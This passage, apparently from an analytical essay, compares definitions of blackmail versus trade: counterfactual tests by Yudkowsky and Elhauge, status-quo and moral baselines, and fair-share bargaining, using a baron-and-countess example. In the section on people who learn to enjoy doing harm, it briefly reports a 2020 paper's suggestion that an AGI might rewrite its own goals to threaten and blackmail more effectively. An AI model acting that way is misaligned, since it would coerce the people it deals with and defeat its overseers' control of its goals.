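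She may not need to refuse every time. If the blackmailer demands *y* and would lose *x* by carrying out the threat, he expects to lose by threatening her once her chance of refusing is above *y*/(*x* + *y*). (The commenter gave 1 − *x*/*y*, which is close to this only when *x* is small compared with *y*.) For the original baron the threshold is one in eleven, so a commitment to refuse 10 per cent of the time is enough to deter him. If he threatens her anyway, she loses 19 on average, compared with 100 if she always refused. No such policy deters a blackmailer who would gain from publication.

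This is a good argument for the cost condition, but it doesn't support the binding condition. A known policy of refusal can also deter a baron who hasn't bound himself and relies instead on a gossip or his temper, because he would drop hints or want revenge only if he had expected her to pay.

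## Definitions based on what the blackmailer would otherwise do

If a policy of refusal deters everyone who would lose by carrying out his threat, whether or not he has committed himself to it, a definition of blackmail could require that loss without requiring commitment. Three tests take roughly this approach. Each depends on what would happen if one feature of the situation were different, and none refers to commitment.

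### Three imagined situations

In his exchange with Armstrong, Yudkowsky asks whether the blackmailer would still bother to carry out the threat if the target ignored such threats. He later made the same point using a rock, which ignores everything. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a 2025 forum thread, quotes his example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with an extra option, Nuke, which leaves both players with −100. A player might threaten to press Nuke unless the other cooperates, and then exploit that cooperation. A player facing a rock would have no reason to press it. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should respond to offers that benefit both sides, but should respond to threats no more than a rock would.

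In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), Elhauge calls a threat contrived if the speaker would not have done the threatened act had he been unable to make the threat. If he would have done it anyway, he is giving an uncontrived warning. The speaker's wording and motives matter only as evidence of what he would have done.

One of Elhauge's examples is *Wolf v. Marlton*, a New Jersey case from 1959. A couple had agreed to buy a house in a new development, but then decided to divorce and wanted their deposit back. They threatened to go through with the purchase and resell the house to someone chosen to lower the value of the developer's other plots. They had the legal right to sell to anyone they liked. But if they had been unable to make the threat, they would have had no reason to turn away ordinary buyers, so Elhauge considers the threat contrived. If an unwelcome buyer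 had offered them 10 per cent above the market price, telling the developer about him would have been a warning. If he had been one of two bidders with equal chances, truthfully reporting those odds would also have been a warning, but claiming that he was certain to get the house would have been contrived.

A commenter on Armstrong's post *Extortion and trade negotiations* distinguished extortion from trade by how the target fares instead of by what the threatener does. The target of extortion is better off if others know she is unwilling to give in, while someone with a chance to trade is better off if they know she is willing to deal.

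| Test | What we imagine | What we then ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore test (Yudkowsky) | The target ignores such threats, and the threatener knows it | Would he still do the harmful act? |
| No-threat test (Elhauge) | He has no way to make the threat | Would he still do the harmful act? |
| Known-refuser test (the commenter) | Others know that the target refuses | Is she better off than if they knew she would accept? |

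Suppose a man plays loud music and asks $10 to turn it down. If he simply likes loud music, most people would call this a trade. If he plays it only so that the neighbours will pay him to stop, most would call it extortion. In both cases a neighbour must choose between the noise and losing $10, so we can't tell the cases apart from her options alone. The ignore test and the known-refuser test both distinguish them, because the extortionist would stop playing if he knew that nobody would pay. The no-threat test is less clear, because the extortionist might keep playing even if he couldn't threaten anyone, in the hope that a neighbour would offer him money to stop.

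The ignore test can fail when a blackmailer wants a reputation for carrying out threats. A reply in the nuclear thread gives the example of someone who occasionally nukes a rock to show his other victims that they would gain nothing by turning into rocks. He would carry out his threat against a target who ignored him, so he passes the test if we imagine only that target ignoring him. The test catches him only if we imagine that all his victims ignore threats. The no-threat test avoids this problem because nobody can build a reputation for carrying out threats in a world without them.

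### What is wrong with a contrived threat

Elhauge compares three outcomes: things stay as they are, the victim gives in, or the threatener carries out the threat. The victim prefers them in that order. The threatener most wants her to give in, and his threat is contrived if he would rather leave things as they are than carry it out. The table applies this to the baron, first without and then with the newspaper's offer of 150 for his story, and lists his payoff first.

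| | Things stay as they are | The countess pays | The baron reveals | Kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No newspaper, he demands 10 | (0, 0) | (10, −10) | (−100, −100) | Contrived |
| Newspaper's offer, he demands 60 | (0, 0) | (60, −60) | (50, −100) | Uncontrived |

If a law stops the baron in the first row from making his threat, he stays silent and the countess keeps her money. If it stops the baron in the second row, he sells the story, so he gets 50 instead of 60 and she loses 100 instead of 60. The law leaves them both worse off in that case, provided that her payment would have bought his silence.

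Elhauge goes further, arguing that even people who might make contrived threats are better off if courts refuse to enforce the resulting agreements. He mainly considers parties who use threats to change an existing contract. People who expect such threats demand better terms at the outset and invest less in the relationship. If a change would benefit the two sides taken together, the one who wants it can offer the other a share of the gain, so he doesn't need a threat. Some contrived threats also fail, causing harm if the threatener carries them out and a pointless quarrel if he doesn't.

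This is persuasive for people who negotiate a contract, because its terms can reflect the risk. It is less persuasive for the baron and the countess, who have no contract, because the baron would give up 10 under a ban and get nothing in return. When Elhauge turns to blackmail, he relies instead on the harm to the victim and on the effort blackmailers waste collecting and documenting secrets only to move money from one person to another. Those seem good enough reasons for a ban, though they wouldn't persuade the baron to agree to one.

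Elhauge uses "blackmail" in its legal sense, demanding money to keep information secret, rather than defining it as a contrived threat. He finds both contrived threats and uncontrived warnings among the cases. A blackmailer who would gain nothing significant by disclosure is probably making a contrived threat. Elhauge argues that few people would collect convincing proof and publish it for a trivial benefit, because collecting it takes real effort and publishing it risks a libel suit. This is his answer to the objection that gossip takes little effort, so the blackmailer might have talked anyway.

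An investigative reporter who asks for money to drop a story he would otherwise print is giving a warning. A deal benefits both him and his subject, but his readers lose the information. Elhauge thinks the law is right to void the deal if the secret is a crime, because the readers' interest should then prevail. He is less sure if the secret is merely embarrassing. He also points out that lawsuits usually end with one side paying and the other agreeing to keep quiet, which fits broad definitions of blackmail, although nobody treats it as blackmail. By then the parties have gathered the evidence and tend to dislike each other, so a threat to disclose it is especially likely to be uncontrived.

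### The letters, the MacGuffin and the profiting source

The original baron's threat counts as blackmail under all three tests, but the other two cases are harder to classify. The baron wouldn't publish the letters if the countess ignored him or if he had no way to threaten her, and she would keep her 10 if he knew she would refuse.

| Case | Ignore test | No-threat test | Known-refuser test |
|---|---|---|---|
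| The baron's letters | Blackmail | Contrived | Extortion |
| The owner who won't sell the MacGuffin for £10 | Depends on what "ignore" means | Contrived | Depends on what the buyer refuses |
| The source who would sell his story anyway | Not blackmail | Uncontrived | Trade |

The MacGuffin's owner values it at £9 but refuses to sell it for £10 or less. If he had no way to hold out for more, he would take the £10, so his refusal is contrived. Elhauge recognises this problem in the case of a business whose premises are worth more to it than to any other tenant. Any rent above the least the landlord would accept reflects a contrived threat by the landlord, who would have taken less if he couldn't insist on more, and any rent below the most the tenant would pay reflects a contrived threat by the tenant. Because both sides have made contrived threats, the test gives neither a special right to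 escape the contract. Elhauge concludes that the test doesn't help in such cases, and that courts should enforce whatever price the two sides reach.

The test works better if there is a market. If other buyers would pay £500 for the MacGuffin, an owner who turns down £10 is giving a warning. In another of Elhauge's examples, Bill Gates arrives at an emergency room and the doctor refuses to treat him for less than $1 billion. Her threat is contrived because she would have treated him for her usual fee if she had been unable to make it. Elhauge also counts a threat as contrived if a seller has cut a buyer off from other sellers to overcharge her. That would cover the baron who bought the winged sandal to resell it to the countess, a case that Armstrong's binding condition left out.

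The ignore test's verdict on the MacGuffin depends on what ignoring the owner's demand means. If the buyer ignores it but keeps offering £9.50, he will eventually accept, so his refusal counts as blackmail. If she behaves like a rock and offers nothing, he keeps an object he values at £9, so his refusal is innocent. The known-refuser test is similarly ambiguous. The buyer values the MacGuffin at £1,000, so she loses a good bargain if the owner knows she will never buy it, but she gains if he knows she will never pay more than £9.50. Both tests can therefore distinguish the letters from the MacGuffin when the question is whether to deal at all, but they can't determine which price is extortionate.

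The source who would profit by publishing raises the opposite problem. Suppose the baron has the newspaper's offer and can give the countess the only copies of the letters. He would sell the story if she ignored him or if he couldn't contact her. She loses 60 if he knows she will pay and 100 if he knows she won't. He isn't a blackmailer under any of the three tests, but many people would call him one.

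Elhauge could say that such a deal is wrong because it hides information from other people, but it seems unlikely that anyone's main objection to the baron is that newspaper readers won't learn of his affair. Alternatively, the source might be innocent only up to a certain price. Elhauge discusses a supplier who has agreed to deliver metal castings at 50 cents each and then faces higher costs. Its competitors now charge 55 cents. A threat to stop deliveries unless the price rises to 55 cents may be a warning, but a threat to stop unless it rises to 75 is contrived, because a smaller increase would have been enough. Similarly, the baron would have settled for 50, so his demand for 90 looks mostly contrived. But the countess would have paid nearly 100, so her refusal to pay 90 is as contrived as the MacGuffin buyer's refusal to pay £999. In the castings case, the original contract decides between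 the two sides, but the baron and the countess have nothing comparable.

The tests also cover some threats that hardly anyone would call blackmail. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions criminal prosecution as a "legitimate" threat that is hard to separate cleanly from extortion. A state that imprisons thieves only to deter theft wouldn't imprison them if they ignored the threat or if it couldn't announce the penalty, and thieves would gain if the state knew that prison would never deter them. Elhauge avoids this result by setting aside cases where the threatener already has the power to compel what he demands. The restriction is sensible, but anyone who adopts it needs to know who may compel whom before applying the test.

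### People who learn to enjoy doing harm

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example of a costly threat. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. Her threat is blackmail by all three tests. But if she came to enjoy the thought of Bob's ruin enough to value it at $600, she would press the button even if he ignored her, and her threat would become an offer to give up that pleasure for $1,000.

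One forum commenter saw that this gives people a perverse incentive to become sadists. If others refuse threats but accept offers, sadists have an advantage because their threats look like offers. Becoming a sadist would take a person some effort, but an AI system might be able to do it directly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence might have reason to change its own goals to bargain, threaten and blackmail more effectively.

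Simple sadism would not serve Alice well. Even after Bob sent her the $1,000, she would still gain $100 by pressing the button, so he would have no reason to pay. She needs a kind of malice that makes her want to ruin him only if he refuses.

The commenter also answered the example of the sadists, arguing that they would not have changed themselves if they hadn't expected people to give in. We can therefore apply the test one step earlier, to Alice's decision to become malicious. If nobody could make threats, or everybody ignored them, she would have had no reason to change herself, so her threat is still contrived.

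Elhauge says much the same about anger. People may work themselves into a rage to make their threats more believable, and that rage is contrived too. A loan shark may make himself someone who always punishes non-payment, and so kill a debtor even in secret, when the killing does nothing for his reputation. Anger is also easy to fake and hard to measure. Elhauge therefore thinks courts are right to look for an objective reason or a concrete benefit behind a threatened act, even though they will sometimes penalise people who were genuinely angry.

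Looking one step earlier also settles the case of the baron who has already given his agent irrevocable orders. Elhauge points out that Schelling could call the baron's statement to the countess a warning because Schelling looked at the baron's incentives immediately before the statement. Elhauge asks whether the baron would have given those orders if he had been unable to threaten anyone. He wouldn't have, so the threat is contrived.

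Bob may not know how Alice came to be malicious, and a commenter in the nuclear thread works out what a target should do in that case. In his example, the target gets 10 if both sides cooperate, 2 if it gives in to an extortionist, and −100 if the extortionist presses Nuke. A fraction *x* of opponents are natural extortionists, who nuke anyone who refuses. The rest predict the target's policy perfectly and become extortionists only if it will give in. A target that gives in therefore always gets 2, while one that refuses gets −100*x* + 10(1 − *x*) on average, which is better if *x* is below about 7.3 per cent. The commenter doubts that natural extortionists are that common.

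Another participant asked about an agent that became an extortionist because most of the people it expected to meet would give in, without considering this particular target. Such an agent is like the baron who never reads the countess's policy. Its threat counts as contrived under Elhauge's test, but may still not be worth resisting.

Nobody may even have chosen the harmful disposition. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes several hypothetical photographers who sell couples the evidence of their adultery. One sets out to catch them, and another catches them by accident while photographing something else. A third works in places where lovers often meet, though not for that reason. Photographers who work elsewhere can't make a living and change jobs, so only those like him are left. He would go on taking the same pictures, at least for a while, if we took away his power to threaten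 anyone tomorrow, but he would have left the trade long ago if couples had never paid.

The no-threat test gives different answers here depending on whether we apply it to this photographer's choice or to the process that kept him in business. Applying it to his choice seems right if we want to know whether he has done anything wrong. The process is more useful to consider for someone designing an agent to resist blackmail, as Armstrong was, because couples who refuse to pay can shrink the trade even if no photographer responds to incentives.

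### Whether any successful threat fits the definition

The most serious difficulty comes from the baron's original game. Suppose he and the countess meet once, neither can commit in advance, and both reason by backward induction. His threat does not change what he would get from revealing the affair or from staying silent, so if she refuses, he will reveal it only if he would have done so anyway.

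So in this setting, no contrived threat is credible. The ignore test gives the same result, since a countess who has refused for good has ignored the blackmailer. Both tests seem to classify as blackmail exactly the threats that nobody would believe. If the inhabitants of Yudkowsky's "land of no precommitments" reason like this, nobody there ever makes money from what he calls blackmail. The only people who might make money from threats are those who would gain by carrying them out, and the tests don't count their threats as blackmail.

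One reply is that a definition has to say what kind of act blackmail is, not guarantee that it ever works. If everyone could detect lies perfectly, nobody would gain by lying, but the word "lie" would still mean the same thing. Suppose a baron threatens a countess but wouldn't carry out the threat, because doing so would leave him worse off. If she realizes this, he has attempted blackmail and failed. If she believes him, he has succeeded by bluffing. Elhauge wants his test to cover bluffs because a bluff that worked must have looked credible enough to the victim, and he sees no point in asking courts to investigate exactly how credible it was.

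That reply alone would be a little disappointing, because it implies that blackmail only works on the ill-informed. But the proof that contrived threats are empty assumes that making a threat doesn't affect what the threatener will later want to do. Elhauge thinks this assumption is often false. Two other legal scholars, Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar, propose that courts should enforce a change to a contract if the threat behind it was credible. Elhauge answers that a threat can be both credible and contrived. Someone who has made a threat may lose face or damage his reputation by backing down. He may also have prepared for it, for instance by taking on debts so that he would have less money to pay in damages if he broke the contract.

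He adds a mechanism that depends on timing. A supplier who would lose money by never delivering can withhold his goods one day at a time. The customer suffers every day, while the supplier suffers only later, if the customer sues or refuses to pay. The supplier can therefore expect the customer to give in before the delay costs the supplier much, which makes it worth withholding the goods for another day. In *Austin v. Loral*, a case that Elhauge discusses, a supplier threatened to stop delivering gear parts to a company that needed them for the Navy's radar sets. It demanded higher prices, even for parts it had already delivered, and it also demanded all the gear orders under a second contract. Elhauge argues that a supplier worried only about its costs would hardly have insisted on supplying more of the same parts.

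Credibility would also make a poor definition because it can depend on the rule we are trying to choose. Suppose a supplier would carry out his threat only to build a reputation that will bring him profitable deals later. If courts enforce those deals, his threat is credible, so under Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's rule they should enforce this deal too. If courts don't enforce those deals, his threat isn't credible, and the rule gives them no reason to start enforcing them. Elhauge's question has the same answer either way, since a supplier who could never make threats would have no such reputation to build.

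The no-threat test also covers most of the baron's substitutes for commitment. If he had been unable to threaten anyone, he would not have dropped hints to the gossip, made an example of the first countess or left 120 with the banker. Applying the test doesn't require a list of these substitutes, because the result depends only on whether he would have used them without being able to threaten anyone.

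This definition can handle even sincere anger. A baron might be furious if the countess refused to pay, because he had expected the money. Without the threat, he would not have demanded money, she would not have refused, and he would not have become furious, so his threat is contrived even if his anger is real. But if a baron is already so bitter about the end of the affair that he is going to publish the letters, he is giving a warning.

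The sale of the letters is a harder case. The countess's rival would gain 25 by publishing them if she kept her post, so once he has them, his threat is an uncontrived warning. But the baron would lose 100 in the scandal, and he agreed to sell for 20 only because he expected her to resign. If the rival could not have threatened her, he would have published the letters, so the baron would have wanted at least 100 for them. They were worth no more than 25 to the rival, so there would have been no sale. The threat is therefore contrived if we start from before the sale. As with Alice's malice, the earlier starting point gives the more sensible answer.

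Yudkowsky's view of rational agents gives a different reply to the objection that the definition is empty. A baron who follows the best policy might reveal the affair if the countess refused, even though he would have kept quiet in a world without threats, so his threat would be both contrived and credible. It might still never succeed, because a countess of the same kind would have a policy of ignoring it. But the lack of successful blackmail would not be a fault in the definition, because she would be using the definition to decide which proposals to ignore, and the baron would leave her alone as a result.

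It is less certain that the baron would leave the countess alone. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* doubts that this kind of reasoning prevents threats, because the baron has as much reason to ignore the countess's policy as she has to ignore his. If he ignores it and she still refuses, the affair becomes public, and both the ignore test and the no-threat test would correctly classify what he did as blackmail.

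## Definitions based on a baseline or a fair share

A baron who could sell his story to a newspaper isn't a blackmailer under the counterfactual tests, but people might understandably call him one. The countess has both her money and her reputation before he approaches her, and afterwards she has to give up one. This suggests comparing her options with a baseline, the outcome against which we judge whether a proposal harms or benefits its target. Armstrong and his readers usually call it the default or the status quo.

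*Extortion and trade negotiations* models extortion as a game tree. The blackmailer either lets the default happen or makes a threat. If he makes one, the victim resists or surrenders, and if she resists, he either carries it out or doesn't. Armstrong counts a threat as extortion if carrying it out would leave the victim worse off than the default. A threat alone isn't enough, since traders constantly threaten to walk away.

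In the baron's game, the default is for him to keep quiet and ask for nothing, which gives the countess 0. Paying gives her −10 and exposure gives her −100, so he has made both of her options worse than the default. A buyer who won't pay the MacGuffin owner's price ends up without the MacGuffin, as she would have if he had never offered it for sale.

In the comments on Armstrong's 2013 post, the reader Alejandro1 gave a similar definition in general terms. A blackmailer announces that the status quo is no longer possible. The victim can now either lose some amount, to the blackmailer's benefit, or lose more. This definition doesn't mention commitment, so it covers a bluffing or angry baron as well as one who has given orders to an agent. It also covers the baron with the newspaper's offer, provided the status quo is silence.

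Another commenter, Pentashagon, objected that the definition also fits robbery, and perhaps criminal justice and the bad publicity that deters adulterers. Alejandro1 agreed that robbery was extortion. He excluded the other two because by "status quo" he meant roughly what the victim could reasonably expect before the threat, and people already expect courts and gossip. The definition therefore depends heavily on what counts as reasonable. Armstrong remarks that many boycotts during the civil rights movement might count as extortion, depending on the default, although the boycotters were demanding fair treatment.

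### Whether the status quo is a fact

Richard Kennaway, another commenter on the 2013 post, saw no difficulty here. He said the zero point is "not assumed, but objective: the state of things before the negotiation". Compared with that state, he argued, the baron's threat leaves the countess worse off whether she yields or refuses, whereas a shopkeeper only gives his customer an additional option.

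Armstrong replied with pairs of proposals. A government can tell a shopkeeper to pay his taxes so that the police will protect him from criminals, or so that the police won't smash up his shop. Someone can offer to sell you an object, or to sell you back one he has stolen from you. Armstrong argued the consequences of paying and not paying are the same within each pair, and only the starting point differs. He added that people seldom agree about the starting point, especially if they have dealt with each other for a long time. Kennaway thought the examples were all clear enough, and that any border looks blurry from close up.

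Vladimir Nesov raised a deeper objection. Suppose a landslide is already heading for your uninsured house when an engineer offers to divert it for money. The house is still standing, but the engineer isn't extorting anything from you. The baseline therefore has to be a forecast of what will happen without a deal, not the state of things when the negotiation begins. But if the baron has irrevocably ordered his agent to publish on Friday, the forecast also includes the scandal, and his demand counts as an offer of rescue.

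Nesov asked what distinguishes the landslide from the opponent's decision procedure. To get the usual answer, we have to include the landslide in the forecast and leave out the baron's orders, although both are facts about the world. We could leave out only what he did solely to threaten the victim, but then we would be back to Elhauge's test and would have to acquit the baron who would sell his story anyway. Otherwise we need a rule about which of the other side's actions the victim has to accept. Kennaway is right that people often apply such a rule without noticing, but that doesn't make the rule part of the situation before the negotiation.

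### A child, a photograph and a car

A man walking past a pond offers to rescue a drowning child if the father pays $1,000. The child would have drowned if nobody had walked past, so the man seems to be selling a service. But if we expect passers-by to save drowning children, he is threatening to withhold help the father could count on. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed a drowning man in an influential 1969 essay on coercion. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on that essay, explains that the rescuer is making a threat if people normally save the drowning and an offer if they normally don't.

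The photographers who sell couples the evidence of their adultery are hard cases for a similar reason. If a photographer set out to catch the couple, most people would take his silence as the baseline. But if he caught them by accident and is about to exhibit the picture, he can say that he is charging a fee for withdrawing it.

One of Armstrong's readers suggested that the default should be whatever outcome the parties would otherwise reach by bargaining, which saves them the bargaining. This would usually protect the countess. A scandal costs her and the baron 100 each, so silence is better for the two of them together unless a newspaper offers him more than 200. But if one offers 250, he gains 150 by publishing and she loses 100, so the rule makes publication the default. It seems odd that a higher bid from a newspaper should give him a better right to expose her. The reader accepted that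 fairness and incentives also matter, but then efficiency alone can't determine the default.

In one test case from Armstrong's follow-up thread, a man agrees to make a car for £100. The contract doesn't mention the colour, because black paint costs £1 and green paint £150, and the buyer prefers black anyway. The maker then commits to painting the car green, at a large loss, unless the buyer pays another £10. Armstrong asked Kennaway whether the status quo was a black car, a green car or just a car. Kennaway answered that both sides had reasonably presumed the car would be black, so the maker was breaking the contract.

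That verdict is sensible, but it relies on a presumption about what people mean when they leave something out. If green paint cost £2, the presumption would be weaker. If green were the cheaper colour, the extra £10 would look like an ordinary charge for black. Yudkowsky called the demand blackmail as long as green costs more, because the maker would have no reason to use green if the buyer were a rock. His test is easier to apply here because we don't need to know what the contract left unsaid.

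### Expected, moral and legal baselines

Nozick held that a threat would leave its target worse off than the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* shows why he needed such a comparison. "Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it, but a pharmaceutical company could propose the same exchange to a patient who needs its drug.

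Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* separates two baselines in Nozick's account: what normally happens and what morality requires. They give different results in Nozick's example of an owner who beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick let the recipient's preference decide between the baselines. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, under which he isn't beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

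If the baseline were only the usual course of events, the baron could turn threats into offers by making the harm routine. He could publish one of the countess's letters every month until she came to expect it, then charge her to skip a month. This baseline would also class some ordinary trade as threats. According to a companion handout also titled *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer.

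Letting the recipient's preferences decide every case, as the philosopher Michael Gorr proposed, doesn't work either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most people would prefer free electricity, so by this test a company that cuts off customers for not paying would be coercing them.

Many philosophers therefore choose a moral baseline. Alan Wertheimer, the best known of them, thinks that a threat proposes to make someone worse off than he ought to be, which often means violating his rights. *On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White 2017) contains an example that shows why this view is appealing. A private investigator may refuse to look into the theft of your jewels unless you pay him $1,000, but a police detective may not. You face the same loss and price in both cases, but the detective already has a duty to investigate.

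The drawback is that we can't tell whether a proposal is a threat until we know what the two sides owe each other. *Coercive Wage Offers*, by the philosopher David Zimmerman, raises this objection in discussing critics who say that capitalism is unjust partly because employers coerce workers. If coercion means making people worse off than justice requires, these critics have to establish the injustice first, so they can't use the coercion to prove it.

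Blackmail in the legal sense causes a further problem, since the blackmailer often threatens something he has a right to do. Berman (2011), in *Blackmail*, defines it as an impermissible threat to do something permissible, and notes that what is legally permissible may differ from what is morally permissible. In one of his examples, an acquaintance learns that a man is unfaithful to his wife and demands $10,000 to keep quiet. Berman takes the common view to be that telling the wife would be both lawful and morally permissible, but that the demand is neither. In another example, an acquaintance demands $10,000 not to reveal that a man is gay, when revealing it would be lawful but morally wrong.

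| Proposal | Expected baseline | Moral baseline | Legal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slave owner offers to skip a beating | Offer | Threat | Offer, if the law allows beatings |
| The acquaintance demands money not to reveal an affair | Threat, if people usually keep quiet | Offer, if telling the wife is permissible | Offer |
| The acquaintance demands money not to reveal that a man is gay | Threat, if people usually keep quiet | Threat | Offer |
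| The detective demands money to investigate | Threat | Threat | Threat |

The demand over the affair might count as a threat only under the expected baseline, and Berman doubts that expectations can explain why the demand is wrong. He keeps the moral baseline but considers the particular blackmailer's beliefs. Telling a wife about an affair may be right if someone has thought hard about it and concluded that she ought to know. A blackmailer who has reached that conclusion is offering to do wrong by staying silent for money, while one who hasn't is threatening to do wrong by telling her. Berman considers the second case more likely, because a man willing to sell his silence has little reason to do the hard thinking that would lead him to conclude he should speak. His disclosure would therefore probably be wrong, even though another person's might not be.

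Berman's theory doesn't require a commitment or even an intention to carry out the threat. He compares a blackmailer without that intention to a robber with an unloaded gun. The theory also allows exceptions, such as a friend of the wife who believes she should know her husband's secret but desperately needs money for his child's operation. If the husband refuses to pay for silence, the friend tells her, partly relieved that he can now do his duty.

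However, a theory of when blackmailers act wrongly doesn't necessarily help their victims decide when to refuse. Suppose a malicious baron is going to publish the countess's letters out of spite. On Berman's account he threatens to wrong her, but refusing won't deter him, and she may do better to pay if her money would stop him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice depended on what was at issue. A court deciding whether to punish the baron may therefore need a different baseline from a countess deciding whether to pay him.

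### Dividing what silence saves

Oscar Cunningham's first definition covered every example Armstrong could think of. Cunningham then argued that blackmail and trade have the same structure. The MacGuffin is worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to the buyer. Suppose the owner hands it over, and the buyer gives him £9 and puts the other £991 on the table. Both are now as well off as before, and they have £991 to divide.

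Suppose that keeping some letters secret is worth £*M* to the blackmailer and £*N* to the victim. The blackmailer destroys the letters, and each of them contributes what the secrecy is worth to them. Both are then as well off as if he had published, and they have £*M* + £*N* to divide. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise notes that a payment that prevents the threatened harm leaves both sides better off than the worst case, as a sale does.

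Cunningham thought the letters *feel* different because there is an obvious way to divide the money. Each person takes back what he or she put in, which amounts to destroying the letters without asking for anything. He called this a Schelling point, an outcome that people settle on because it stands out to all of them. A blackmailer who asks for money is greedily going past it. Cunningham's advice was always to demand a fair share, so the victim should insist on her full £*N* and pay nothing. (He wrote £*M*, apparently by mistake.)

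This example shows how much depends on which division we treat as obvious. Suppose publication would cost the baron 20 and the countess 100. If we start from publication, they have −20 and −100, and silence saves them a total of 120. An equal split gives each of them 60, so he should end up with 40 and she with −40, which means she pays him 40. If we start from silence, they both have 0, staying silent creates no gain to divide, and she pays nothing.

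The starting point in bargaining theory is the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. If the disagreement point is publication, an equal split of the gains from agreeing requires the victim to pay the blackmailer half the difference between her loss from publication and his.

| Effect of publication | Payment if publication is the disagreement point | Payment if silence is the disagreement point |
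|---|---|---|
| Baron loses 20, countess loses 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Both lose 100, as in the original game | 0 | 0 |
| Baron gains 50 from the newspaper, countess loses 100 | 75 | 0 |

The original baron's demand for 10 is unfair by this standard whichever point we start from, because he has as much to lose as she does. For the baron with the newspaper's offer, we can use the standard to set a price, which we couldn't do with the counterfactual tests. The standard doesn't settle whether he may start from publication, but if he may, a demand for 60 is modest and a demand for 90 is too much.

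If we take the definition of a disagreement point literally, the fair payment depends on what the baron would do without a deal. If he would lose 20 by publishing and hasn't bound himself, he would stay silent, so the countess owes him nothing. If he has given an agent irrevocable orders to publish, he loses 20 and she loses 100 unless they agree, and her fair payment rises to 40. He could therefore acquire a claim to that amount just by binding himself. Cunningham's obvious division rules this out, but only because it treats silence as the starting point whatever the baron has arranged.

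### The ultimatum game and the 99.9 per cent seller

In the comments on Armstrong's post, wedrifid compared blackmail to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. By backward induction she should accept any positive amount, but a player known to reject unfair offers may get better ones. Wedrifid suggested that calling something blackmail is what the decision to reject an unfair offer "feels like from the inside". He described this as about two-thirds serious, and admitted that some people comply with demands they themselves call extortion.

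Nesov thought this account was satisfactory because it derived both refusal and fairness from the structure of the game, but what counts as fair also depends on the baseline. In the ultimatum game, everyone can see the money and knows that refusal leaves both players with nothing. The baron and the countess first have to decide what they are dividing. If it is the 120 that they save by avoiding publication, a demand for 40 gives each of them half, and she has no complaint. If the baseline is silence, there is nothing to divide, and he is asking for 40 of her money. The ultimatum game can represent either view, so it can't be used to choose between them.

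The comparison does more to explain unfair sales, such as when Armstrong's seller demands 99.9 per cent of a civilisation's value for the bauble that can save it. Only about 0.1 per cent of the civilisation's people would survive the purchase, but without it everyone would die. If the baseline is what happens when nobody sells the bauble, the seller is making an offer, because the civilisation is better off buying even at his price. On the fair-share view, the objection to the baron's demand also applies to his.

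Yudkowsky treated the case as a problem of dividing the gains from trade. The seller would lose almost nothing by giving up the bauble, so suppose that a fair price is 50 per cent. The civilisation could provably precommit to paying no more than 10 per cent. A seller who follows causal decision theory would accept, since 10 per cent is better than nothing. Yudkowsky thought it quite likely that a rational agent would instead refuse any price noticeably worse for it than the fair price. If both sides do this, neither gains by insisting on an unfair price, whether the civilisation's 10 per cent or the seller's 99.9.

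Refusing would be terrible if the seller won't lower his price. The civilisation could reduce this risk by accepting the 99.9 per cent demand half of the time. The seller would then get 49.95 per cent on average, slightly less than he could get by asking for 50, so he would have no reason to demand more. This works only if he takes the civilisation's policy into account and both sides agree that 50 per cent is fair.

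Yudkowsky said nobody had yet found a good way to identify a fair division, and he left open whether a finished theory would treat unfair sales and blackmail as the same problem. An equal split isn't always the obvious answer. The drowning child's father would pay far more than $2,000 for the rescue, so $1,000 is less than half of what it is worth to him, yet many people would say the passer-by should ask for nothing. A fair-share rule therefore needs a standard for dividing the gains as well as a starting point.

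### Nesov's doubt about the concept

Before he took up the ultimatum game, Nesov had suggested that "blackmail" might describe how people experience the judgment that they shouldn't cooperate, rather than a kind of situation. He was trying to avoid defining blackmail by the status quo or a Schelling point, both of which he found about as confusing as blackmail itself.

His suggestion explains why "don't give in to blackmail" can be unhelpful advice. If we call a demand blackmail only once we have decided to refuse it, following the advice just means refusing what we have already decided to refuse. The suggestion also explains why people quarrel over the label. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public, because each thinks it has good reason to hold out.

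The suggestion seems wrong as a definition of the word, though. A countess who knows that the baron will publish unless she pays can decide that paying is sensible and still call it blackmail, as wedrifid's exceptions allow. People also refuse many offers, such as one for an overpriced sandwich, without calling them blackmail. And if the countess pays when she should have refused, the baron has still blackmailed her, whatever she thought at the time.

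A more plausible version is that people learn to feel this way about proposals when they usually benefit from being known to refuse them. That would explain the feeling without reducing blackmail to it. It would also give Armstrong something he could try to build into an agent, because whether a policy of refusal benefits the agent depends on how other people respond to it. But this version turns Nesov's doubt into the known-refuser test, so it has the same difficulty of deciding whether the policy is to refuse every deal or only deals above a certain price.

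### Replacing a commitment with a norm

Armstrong had hoped to distinguish threats from offers without relying on a disagreement point. By the end of the 2013 discussion, he admitted to "great trouble defining blackmail without a status quo", though he called this an interesting result rather than a problem. We can use a baseline or a fair share to define blackmail without mentioning precommitment, but we then need a norm to fix the starting point. Otherwise, the baron can move it by binding himself.

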